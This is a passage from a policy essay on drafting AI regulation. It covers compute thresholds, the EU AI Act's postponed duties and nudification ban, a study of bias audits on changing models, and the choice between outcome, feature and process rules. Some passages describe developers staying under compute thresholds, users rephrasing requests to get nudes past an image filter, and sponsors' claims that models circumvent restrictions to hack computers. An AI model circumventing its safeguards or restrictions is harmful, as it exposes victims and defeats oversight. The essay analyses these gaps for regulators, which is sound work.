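Changing secret prompts makes results hard to compare between rounds. If a provider's violation rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent after the regulator replaces every question, nobody can tell whether the system improved or the questions got easier. Regulators can keep, say, a third of the questions from one round to the next and judge the trend on those, but every reuse gives the provider another chance to learn them. Carder and colleagues suggested a similar compromise for cars, with "surprise" driving cycles or cycles that regulators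 refresh periodically. To keep prompts secret, an auditor also has to hide them among ordinary traffic or run the model on a computer that the provider can't read, because the provider otherwise sees them when they arrive at its servers.

Measurement in real use is the most broadly useful of these checks, and it needn't be expensive. The road study that caught Volkswagen cost less than many company cars do over their lifetime, and estimates of the company's possible fines reached $46 billion. For a public chatbot, this means sampling real conversations, which raises the same privacy problems as any outside inspection. Measurement in real use also finds harm only after release, so a regulator still needs laboratory tests for dangers too serious to discover first in public.

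None of these checks catches every false report, so the penalty for lying has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a firm that misses a target is fined €5 million, and the regulator catches one false report in three. A firm that admits the miss pays €5 million, while a firm that lies pays, on average, a third of the penalty for a false report. Lying is therefore cheaper if that penalty is below €15 million. A statute that sets the same fine for a bad result and a false report gives firms a reason to lie.

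## Keeping a rule up to date

A firm may report honestly and still be following a rule that no longer fits its product. A list of forbidden content goes out of date when people find new ways to do harm. For example, the EU's 2024 AI Act listed prohibited practices, but the EU did not add nudification systems to the list until July 2026.

Feature requirements tie firms to the methods available when the rule was written. Many platforms look for child sexual abuse images by *hash matching*, which compares each upload with a database of known illegal images. A new AI-generated image is not in the database, so a platform can run the required check and still miss it.

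Outcome rules depend on a baseline, which can change. Suppose a law limited driverless cars to half the human rate of injury crashes in Waymo's comparison, or about 1.9 per million miles. If better automatic brakes then cut the human rate by a third, a limit written as "1.9" would allow three quarters of the new human rate, while one written as "half the human rate" would tighten by itself. But the second limit would also tighten if the worst drivers were the first to switch to robotaxis, even though the remaining drivers drove no better than before.

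### Thresholds of computing power

Legislators who wanted special duties for the most capable AI models chose to identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold.

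*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the usual reasons for this choice. Developers can't train an advanced model without a great deal of computation, and computation can be counted, so it serves as a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do. A firm can also work out the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The calculation is

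operations = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the most operations a chip can do per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's paper on its own language models, applies the formula stage by stage. One small stage took 16 chips 10,674 seconds. With H at 2.25 × 10^15 and U at 0.30, that makes about 1.15 × 10^20 operations. At the same speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 in about 17 days and 10^26 in about 171.

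The developer puts its large model at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23. An inspector could therefore accept that the model is below the threshold without knowing how much of the chips' capacity was used, which makes this easier to check than most other facts about an AI model.

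#### What weakened them

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that somebody monitors, and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions are becoming less true.

*Beyond Training* (2026), citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to get advanced capabilities while staying below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model that is already trained, reuse components of existing models, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or let the model compute for longer when it answers, a stage called *inference*.

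Inference matters a great deal for tasks where software can check the answer. A model that solves a hard programming problem 2 per cent of the time looks weak. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a program picks out any that work, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second figure is a tenth of the EU threshold. Inference compute did not count toward that threshold or the one in the American order.

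*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one, has a similar effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model keeps much of the large model's performance without repeating its training run. The small model may also be small enough to run on private hardware.

Distributed training threatens the first condition. A developer might spread one large training run over many clusters, each too small for anyone to monitor. The run would still exceed the threshold, but the regulator might never learn of it. *The Closing Window* considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and a competent developer might disguise its transfers.

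The threshold can also become too broad over time, covering models that are no longer remarkable. At the speeds in the Thomson calculation, 10^25 operations take about 4.1 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $3 an hour, that costs about $12 million, which many companies could pay. As chips get cheaper, more firms will train models that exceed the threshold but that nobody considers a systemic risk.

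#### Revising the number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add other benchmarks, without a new law. But no calculation shows what the right figure would be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which include a numerical limit. The strictest of these would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and the loosest above 10^27, a thousandfold difference. One of the four sets a separate, lower limit for further training of an existing model, which would cover some of the fine-tuning that a single total can miss. SB 53 addresses the same problem by counting later training towards its 10^26 threshold.

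*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference compute as well as training compute. That would match capability better, but a provider can't know at release how long its customers will run a model on each task, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model for as long as they like. Testing the model with generous computing time is more practical. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. A drafter elsewhere could write: "These duties apply to a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, or which matches such a model on the regulator's tests when given the most computing time per task that the provider sells." A developer then couldn't avoid the duties by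 shifting work from training to inference, though the regulator would also have to keep its tests up to date.

### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that defines dangerous AI by its abilities rather than by computing power. Congress has not passed it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

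The bill also bans some systems that are not yet superintelligent. It defines a "precursor" trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

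Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that existing systems already fit this list. Its strongest evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. The bill applies "greatly" to accelerating research but not to automating it, so a system that automates research could fit the list even if doubling doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

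*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans can't control, so a ban that applied only once a system could overthrow a government would come too late. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which also apply before a bomb is finished. The pause on advanced development would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. That agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a firm could sometimes keep a system after changing it.

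The sponsors may well mean to cover some current systems. If they do, they should specify which in the bill, because a legislator who would vote to ban a future superintelligence might not vote to ban a product that her own office uses. The phrase "could lead to" has no lower limit, and more products will have the listed traits each year. A drafter could set a date and a quantity, as in "a system that completes, without human help, more than half of the research tasks on the agency's list of January 2027." Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would be narrower, but it would need to define the term, which appears once in the September bill without a definition.

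### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for safety components of regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved both dates before any of these duties applied.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
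| Listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The date was moved mainly because the technical standards were late. Without them, a firm would have had to guess what level of accuracy an inspector would accept as "appropriate". The official specifications and guidance that the Act provided as fallbacks were also late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the duties. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date was not worth the extra cost.

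Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who supports the duties would object for the opposite reason, because for another 16 months the Act won't require providers of hiring tools to test them for bias.

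The legislators were right that firms can't meet a standard that nobody has written. But the duties to keep logs and technical documents could have started on time, because a provider can do both without knowing exactly how accurate its tool must be. The new dates also don't depend on the standards being ready, so if the standards were delayed again, the EU would face the same choice in 2027. A drafter who relies on outside standards could put a plain default in an annex to the law, to apply from the start date until something better replaces it.

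The transition rules also favour old designs. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A provider therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. (Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) But many AI products run on another company's language model, which can change even if the firm selling the product changes nothing.

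### When the audited model disappears

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly such changes invalidate an audit. The study simulated an investment fund asking a language model whether to back a start-up and with how much money. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender and university varied. The names suggested six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, making 5,400 queries per run.

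Facchini ran four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October, six models judged six different pitches. The study used 248,400 queries over 13 months.

By the second round, only one of the first four models was still available in the same way. Two had been retired, and the company hosting a third had withdrawn the service Facchini had used to access it. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave to founders from the elite universities.

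| Model first audited | What happened to it | Elite premium, September 2025 | Elite premium, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, but due to shut down on 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €12,966; its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051, from Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn by its host on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
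| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691, from Mistral Large 2512 |

The bias towards elite universities persisted, appearing in all 16 runs that used the original pitch and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't claim this bias is unfair, and chose it because it is large and easy to measure. All 16 runs with the original pitch also favoured women slightly or moderately.

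The measurements did not last nearly as well. GPT-4.1 had the same name and received the same prompts in both years, but its elite premium fell by about a fifth relative to the spread of the amounts. Its preference for French names over White American ones disappeared, and its penalties for British and Chinese universities, compared with American ones, shrank by 79 and 60 per cent. Together, the changes in the nine effects Facchini measured were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). None of the nine changes passed the strictest test on its own, which treats the 36 names as the sample rather than the thousands of queries. So the evidence that the overall pattern changed is good, but the evidence about any single effect is weaker.

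A fixed measure can improve while bias grows, as happened with DeepSeek's successor. Among founders who got money, the gap between elite and other founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, which would have counted as a success under a rule that capped this gap. But the new model also funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often than others, up from 7, so the total gap more than doubled. With Mistral, the gap fell in euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 when divided by the spread of the amounts, as researchers often do to compare models, because the new model's amounts varied much less. A law that limits bias has to specify which measure counts, and that measure may suit one generation of models better than the next.

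#### Notice and re-audits

Facchini also read the public documents of six companies that provide or host the models. Their promised notice before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases the study could check, Mistral and OpenAI had each promised six months and gave three. No contract guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a changelog, but an auditor who saw only the model's replies would not have known.

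New York accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini proposes re-auditing whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. Providers would have to announce changes and label every response with the model version that produced it. Facchini would also have auditors test a provider's successive models as a class, since the bias persisted from one model to the next.

The study has limits. Facchini worked out the theory behind it after seeing the data from the first two rounds. Three of the four successors were tested a year after the originals, so both the passage of time and the change of model may have affected the results. Each model in the second round had at most one repeat, too few to show how much a model's results vary by chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave a clearly larger elite premium after only five weeks, and Facchini can't say whether the model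 had changed. But the case for re-auditing hardly depends on these limits, because regulators can learn little about the size of a successor's bias from an audit of the retired model.

Re-auditing after a change is harder for a real hiring tool than for an invented investment fund. A New York audit usually relies on records of real applicants, and a model installed last week has none, so the auditor would need invented applicants, at least at first. A change that the provider doesn't announce can't trigger a re-audit, so a fixed expiry date is still useful as a backstop. A drafter could combine the two by writing, "A bias audit lapses 60 days after the provider replaces the model or changes its safety filters, and in any case after one year." The law would also have to require providers to tell their customers about such changes.

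Regular checks for unannounced changes need many queries. Facchini could reliably detect a change in the elite premium of about a tenth of a standard deviation with 5,400 queries per run. Detecting a change half that size would take about four times as many.

### Who may change a rule, and how quickly

The quickest ways to change a rule usually involve the fewest people who answer to voters.

| Method | Time it takes | Who can stop a change |
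|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Under eight months for the EU's amending regulation, which was fast; often years | Legislators, who can also amend the text |
| Delegated act | Drafting, then three to six months | The European Parliament or the Council, by objecting |
| Regulator's code | For Ofcom's latest changes, about 17 months from consultation to Parliament, then at least two more | Either House of Parliament, by objecting |
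| Technical standard | Often several years | Mainly the experts on the committee |
| Scheduled update of test questions | A month or less | Often nobody outside the body that writes them |

Of these methods, only legislation can openly reconsider a law's purpose. The EU passed its amending regulation quickly because a deadline was weeks away, but a legislature can't count on such pressure every time a number needs adjusting.

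A *delegated act* is a change that the Commission makes to the less essential parts of an EU law. The Commission can revise the 10^25 threshold this way. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. They can also take back the Commission's power to make these changes at any time. Otherwise, the power renews every five years. This is a reasonable way to change a number, but each body can only reject the Commission's change, not amend it.

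Ofcom's codes work similarly. On 16 November 2026 the government laid changes to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on *proactive technology*, software that searches for illegal content before anyone reports it. Murray (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom now recommends that certain services look for abuse images nobody has identified before. Other measures extend hash matching to terrorist material and remove illegal content from children's feeds. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm.

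The new code fixes the gap in hash matching. But software that looks for unknown images will also flag some innocent ones, and users may reasonably object to having their pictures scanned. Members of Parliament vote only once, to accept or reject the whole arrangement. Ofcom consulted the public first, which caused much of the delay.

Standards bodies do worse on both counts. The EU's AI standards were so late that they delayed the law, and large firms can more easily pay engineers to spend years on a committee than charities can. One advantage of standards is that the people who write them know how the systems work.

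Test questions can change fastest, and China's GB/T 45654-2025 requires new ones at least monthly. This raises few objections as long as the questions only test for a class of output that the law has already defined. But if the class is as vague as "harming the national image", whoever writes the questions decides what is forbidden and can change it within a month without any public decision.

A legislature can let a regulator update a rule more quickly, without giving up control, by setting bounds in the statute. For a computing threshold, the clause might read: "The regulator may set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. It must review the figure every year and publish the test results on which it relies." The drafter should also specify what happens if the regulator misses a review. If the threshold lapses, firms have a reason to delay the review. If the old figure stays in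 force, they have a reason to help the regulator finish, at least when they expect the new figure to be less strict.

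## Choosing and combining the three kinds

Regular reviews can keep a threshold or a code current, but they can't fix a rule of the wrong kind. A cap on fake nudes does little for women who never learn that the pictures exist, however often a regulator adjusts it. A drafter has to match the kind of rule to the harm from the start, and research on older industries suggests how.

### A choice procedure

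Coglianese and Lazer also proposed two tests for choosing among their three types of regulation. If a regulator can measure results, it can set a target for them. If firms are alike enough for one method to suit them all, it can prescribe the method. Management-based regulation is for cases where firms differ and results are hard to measure. A law that forbids AI outputs needs a further test, which is whether anyone can recognise the output. That gives a drafter three questions:

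1. Can a regulator measure the harm in time to act on it? If so, an outcome rule can work.
2. Do experts know which safeguard works, and does it suit nearly every firm? If so, the law can require that feature.
3. Can a reviewer recognise the forbidden output without knowing its context? If so, a content rule can work.

If every answer is no, a process duty is what remains. If several answers are yes, the drafter can combine rules.

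Whether a measurement comes "in time" is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let u be the number of uses a day, r the chance that a use causes harm, s the share of cases that reach the regulator, and k the number of cases it needs. Then

days needed = k / (u × r × s).

Say a chatbot has 2 million conversations a day, one in a million leads to a serious injury, and the regulator hears about 5 per cent of the injuries. It needs about 100 cases to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, and collecting them takes

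100 / (2,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05) = 1,000 days.

The provider will probably have replaced the model by then. Observing ten cases would take only 100 days, but the estimate could be off by about 60 per cent. If the harm is an epidemic started with a model's help, waiting for even one to happen is too late.

On the second question, Schuett and colleagues suggest asking whether best practices exist, how much they depend on context, and how quickly views of responsible behaviour change. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give an example of a practice that may be settled enough to prescribe. A law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks it how to hurt himself.

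Context matters most for the third question. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that an experienced lawyer should spot a court case that a chatbot has invented, but a prisoner representing himself probably won't. Because both receive the same text, a rule that describes only the text can't distinguish a nuisance from a serious harm.

| Harm | Measurable in time? | Known, uniform safeguard? | Recognisable without context? | Likely choice |
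|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries from driverless cars | Yes, except for rare events | Partly | No output to judge | Outcome rule, with process duties for rare events |
| A chatbot's reply to a suicidal user | Slowly | For the first reply | Partly | Feature requirement, with a process duty for longer conversations |
| Sexual images of children | No | Partly | Mostly | Content rule, with a duty to prevent |
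| Invented facts in legal or medical answers | Rarely | No | No | Process duty |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | No | Partly, by experts | Process duty, with limits on what the model can do |

The table classifies harms rather than products, so a single chatbot can appear in four of its five rows. Its provider may therefore face several kinds of rule at once.

### The argument from variety

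Coglianese and Crum think general-purpose AI mostly calls for process duties, because one model has so many uses. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. People use the same model to write recipes, review contracts and summarise medical notes, and each use can go wrong in its own way. Models also differ in design and training, and a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour.

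Fixed prescriptions are least suited to this variety. A regulator would have to foresee the uses and know which design makes each one safe, but a model's abilities often surprise even its developers. A prescription can also backfire. If a law forbade developers to use any data on race, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the developers would find it harder to check for this.

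Performance standards work for narrow uses. A regulator can test an AI braking system like any other brakes. But a standard covers only the problems someone has specified. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general model to pass orders to the kitchen and later lets it answer questions about allergens. A standard for taking orders accurately would not protect a customer with a nut allergy. Requiring developers to publish test scores has the same limitation, and most consumers would struggle to understand the technical reports that developers publish now.

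Liability requires less foresight because courts deal with harms that have already happened, but this is also its main weakness. Claimants may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and the developer, the training data supplier, the firm that adapted the model and the user can all blame one another. Very strict liability could also discourage useful products.

Coglianese and Crum prefer process duties, which require each firm to study how people use its system, choose safeguards, check whether they work and revise them. Outside auditors or officials inspect both the plan and how the firm carries it out. Coglianese and Crum call this a leash because it allows movement but somebody has to keep hold of it. They illustrate it with the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never reached a stable classification of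 her, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

Coglianese and Crum's argument is convincing against a single rulebook for everything a general-purpose model can do, but much weaker against a rule about one harm. A model's ability to write recipes doesn't make it harder to define a realistic nude image of an identifiable person. They accept some fixed rules for well-understood problems, so the disagreement is about how many such problems there are, and that number should grow as safety research matures.

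Process duties also shift the difficulty of handling variety from the drafter to the inspector, who has to judge whether a hundred different plans are good enough. In the first EU platform audits, most auditors given this task checked only that a procedure existed and that the platform had linked each risk to some measure. Coglianese and Crum expect firms to know their own risks better than a regulator does, "assuming they have the right incentives". A firm that profits from a risky feature may lack those incentives, which is why Coglianese and Crum want well-funded regulators as well as plans.

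### Evidence from pollution and food safety

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies in which planning duties seem to have reduced harm. Bennear (2007) found that toxic pollution fell in American states with pollution-prevention planning laws. These laws require factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce it, though several states don't require them to carry out the plan. Minor and Parrett (2017) found that foodborne illness declined after a federal rule required juice producers to plan against contamination, much as meat processors must.

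Both studies looked at harm, or something close to it, so they are better evidence than a count of completed plans. States without planning laws also provide a comparison. If average releases fell from 100 tonnes to 60 in states with such laws and from 100 to 75 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be

(100 − 60) − (100 − 75) = 15 tonnes,

and not the full 40. The comparison can still mislead if the states that passed planning laws were also stricter in other ways.

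The juice result is less clearly a success for planning. The rule also requires producers to reduce the number of the most resistant relevant germs in juice by a factor of 100,000. Some producers had begun to pasteurise after outbreaks in the 1990s, before the rule required anything. The study therefore supports combining a process duty with a measurable standard, which most AI process duties lack.

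The benefits of planning may also fade with each new plan. A factory's first plan can find cheap savings, such as fixing a leaking valve, while its sixth may only repeat the fifth. Coglianese and Crum warn of "slippage" and of firms that merely "go through the motions" unless regulators keep watching. If a first plan cut pollution by 20 per cent and each later plan achieved two thirds as much as the one before, the sixth would cut it by less than 3 per cent. A legislator could require a new plan when the product changes substantially and only a short update otherwise. AI products change often, so their providers should keep finding new risks for longer than a factory would.

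Large American factories report their toxic releases every year, and doctors report many foodborne diseases. AI regulators have few records like these. The closest evidence is Ofcom's survey of children's exposure to harmful content, which found no clear fall in exposure after platforms took on similar duties. A process duty for AI should therefore include some measure of harm from the start, even if the legislature isn't ready to limit that harm. Otherwise nobody will be able to test whether the duty reduces harm, as Bennear did for factories.

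### Principles first, specific rules later

A process duty can be as loose as "reduce risk to an acceptable level" or as exact as a numbered test protocol. For the most advanced models, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles and making them more specific as knowledge improves. They would decide how specific to make each requirement by asking how well experts understand the risk, whether experts know what reduces it, how much firms need certainty, and how closely firms' interests match the public's. Who should write the details depends on who has the expertise and can update them easily, and on whether anyone can oversee the writers.

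A legislature can already list the facts that developers must report about their models, but it can't yet write a detailed rule for auditing training data, because nobody knows all the ways data can make a model dangerous.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
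- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues concede that the difference in interests is a problem for rules as well as principles. A self-interested firm may stretch a vague principle, but it may also follow the letter of a specific rule without serving its purpose. They propose close supervision. Before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some officials might even work permanently in developers' offices. Close supervision also addresses Coglianese and Crum's objection that binding principles work much like liability when nobody can measure compliance. A firm then finds out whether it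 complied only when someone judges it afterwards, whereas an inspector in its offices could tell it sooner.

The plan depends most on whether regulators can judge what they can't specify. The EU's platform auditors often fell back on the platforms' own definitions, but the platforms had also chosen and paid those auditors. A public regulator with skilled staff might do better, which is why Schuett and colleagues consider it urgent to build up regulators.

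American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, when it had become clear that the rules burdened operators and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI companies know more than their regulators, which seems a good reason to start with principles, but nothing then forces a regulator to move on to rules. A drafter could add: "Within two years, the regulator must replace this principle with specific requirements or publish its reasons for keeping it."

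Small firms are a harder case because, unlike a developer worth billions, two people who run a photo app can't pay lawyers to interpret "acceptable". They are more likely to need a rule they can follow without advice.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban on AI systems that digitally undress people combines a content definition with system rules. Its text is only a few sentences long, but it raises most of the difficulties of both approaches.

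#### From Grok to the ban

In January 2026, while Grok was still producing sexualised pictures in large numbers, Ofcom opened an investigation into X. It cited "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X responded by pointing to a statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. Ofcom was still reporting on the case nine months later, most recently on 14 October in its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

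The EU's legislators put much of the responsibility on providers. Their amending regulation of July 2026 added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark generated images. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it can't be used to punish anyone for the January images.

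The ban would have covered only part of that episode anyway, because it is limited to content showing exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. To estimate how many of the 4.4 million images it would cover, somebody would have to reclassify a sample using the ban's definition.

#### The content it covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. Under Recital 12, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts or nipples. Pictures of people in bikinis are outside the ban if they reveal none of these.

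"Realistic" means that the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one. A credible nude of a politician on the moon counts, but a cartoon doesn't. A label reading "made with AI" should make no difference here, because the body looks just as real with it, though the label might take a picture outside the American definitions.

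Consent must be explicit and cover the generation itself, so a woman who agreed to a photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it. The recital allows virtual fitting rooms, medical simulations with the patient's consent, and emergency treatment of patients who can't consent. Article 5(1b) also allows a tool to brighten an existing nude or change its background, as long as it doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity.

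Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive, regardless of consent. It makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, and according to Recital 13 this exception includes testing whether a system complies with the ban. That could let auditors lawfully check this part of a content rule, which they otherwise can't do, but only in countries whose law gives testers such a defence.

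#### When a provider or deployer breaks it

A provider doesn't break the ban each time its system produces a forbidden picture. Article 5(1a) sets out two ways to break it. In symbols, a provider may not offer the system if

I or (F and R and not (P and C)),

where I means that the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, F that such material is a reasonably foreseeable result, R that users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, P that adequate safeguards reliably prevent it, and C that the provider has adequate means to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

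| Part of the test | Kind of rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden material | Content definition | Pictures, and facts about identity and consent |
| I: intended purpose | System rule | Advertising, instructions, design documents |
| F and R: foreseeable and reproducible | System rule | Repeated tests, earlier incidents |
| P: reliable prevention | Feature requirement | Tests of the running service |
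| C: correction | Mostly a process duty | Reports, dates of fixes, repeat tests |

The recital supports the stricter of two possible readings of the article, that a provider needs both prevention and correction rather than just one. A service that can't stop forbidden pictures therefore doesn't comply just by answering complaints quickly.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, none of them compulsory, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. Because of the second condition, a provider can't defend a poor filter by showing that its rivals' filters are equally poor. But "sufficiently reduce" is weaker than the article's "reliably prevent", and a court will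 have to reconcile them. If they conflict, the article should prevail, since a recital can't override it.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making forbidden material, so accidental generation doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A studio that sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a man who makes one at home from his neighbour's photograph probably isn't. The ban then applies only to the provider of his tool, and any case against him depends on other law, such as national criminal law.

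The regulation also determines who investigates. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in the largest platforms, as well as systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group. The AI Office would thus supervise Grok on X, while a national authority would normally supervise a small undressing app built on another company's model. For systems embedded in large platforms, officials are to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. X's second auditor withheld its opinion on matters under investigation, so these documents may offer little on the matters where officials most need information.

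The ban contains no outcome rule. A regulator can use it to close an app and still not know whether fewer women become victims, because users may move to another app. A legislature could add: "The regulator must publish a yearly estimate of the number of people shown in forbidden material, drawn from helplines, police records and providers' reports." The estimate would be rough, but it would show whether enforcement was reducing the harm or only moving it to other apps.

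### Three invented systems

#### A dedicated undressing app

An app's advertisements promise to show "anyone" without clothes. Users upload a photograph of a person, tick a box that reads "I have permission" and receive a nude image of that person.

The AI Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's own instructions and advertising, so the advertisement may be enough to decide the case without the authority testing any safeguards. A cleverer provider would advertise to adults who want nudes of themselves, which are lawful to make. The case would then depend on consent. Under Recital 12, such a system should provide for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" of the person shown.

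To test this, an inspector could upload photographs of 20 adult volunteers from an account that belongs to none of them. The volunteers would agree to the test, so the inspector would break no law, but the app would receive no sign of their agreement except the tick. If it undressed all 20, its consent check would plainly be worthless. Company records could add evidence, for example that most users upload pictures of many different people.

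It is unclear what "reliable" means here, because the recital sets no acceptable error rate. A live face scan that matches the user to the photograph is much better than a tick box, but someone might fool it with a video. The recital also requires compliance with data protection law, and a provider that keeps face scans and nudes of its customers creates a new danger for them.

#### A general image service with weak filters

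A popular photo editor has no sexual purpose. Its filter blocks the words "nude" and "undress", but some users get nudes by describing them in other words.

After the Grok episode, the provider could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. Whether it is "reproducible" is less obvious. Say that one disguised request in 100 gets past the filter. For a user who makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one nude is

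1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

If the service locks an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5 per cent.

The filter is 99 per cent effective against single requests with or without the lock, so an inspector who tested only single requests would miss the difference the lock makes. (A determined user can open new accounts, so the lock's true benefit is smaller.) The Commission's guidance should therefore state how many attempts a tester may make and how many successes make the result reproducible.

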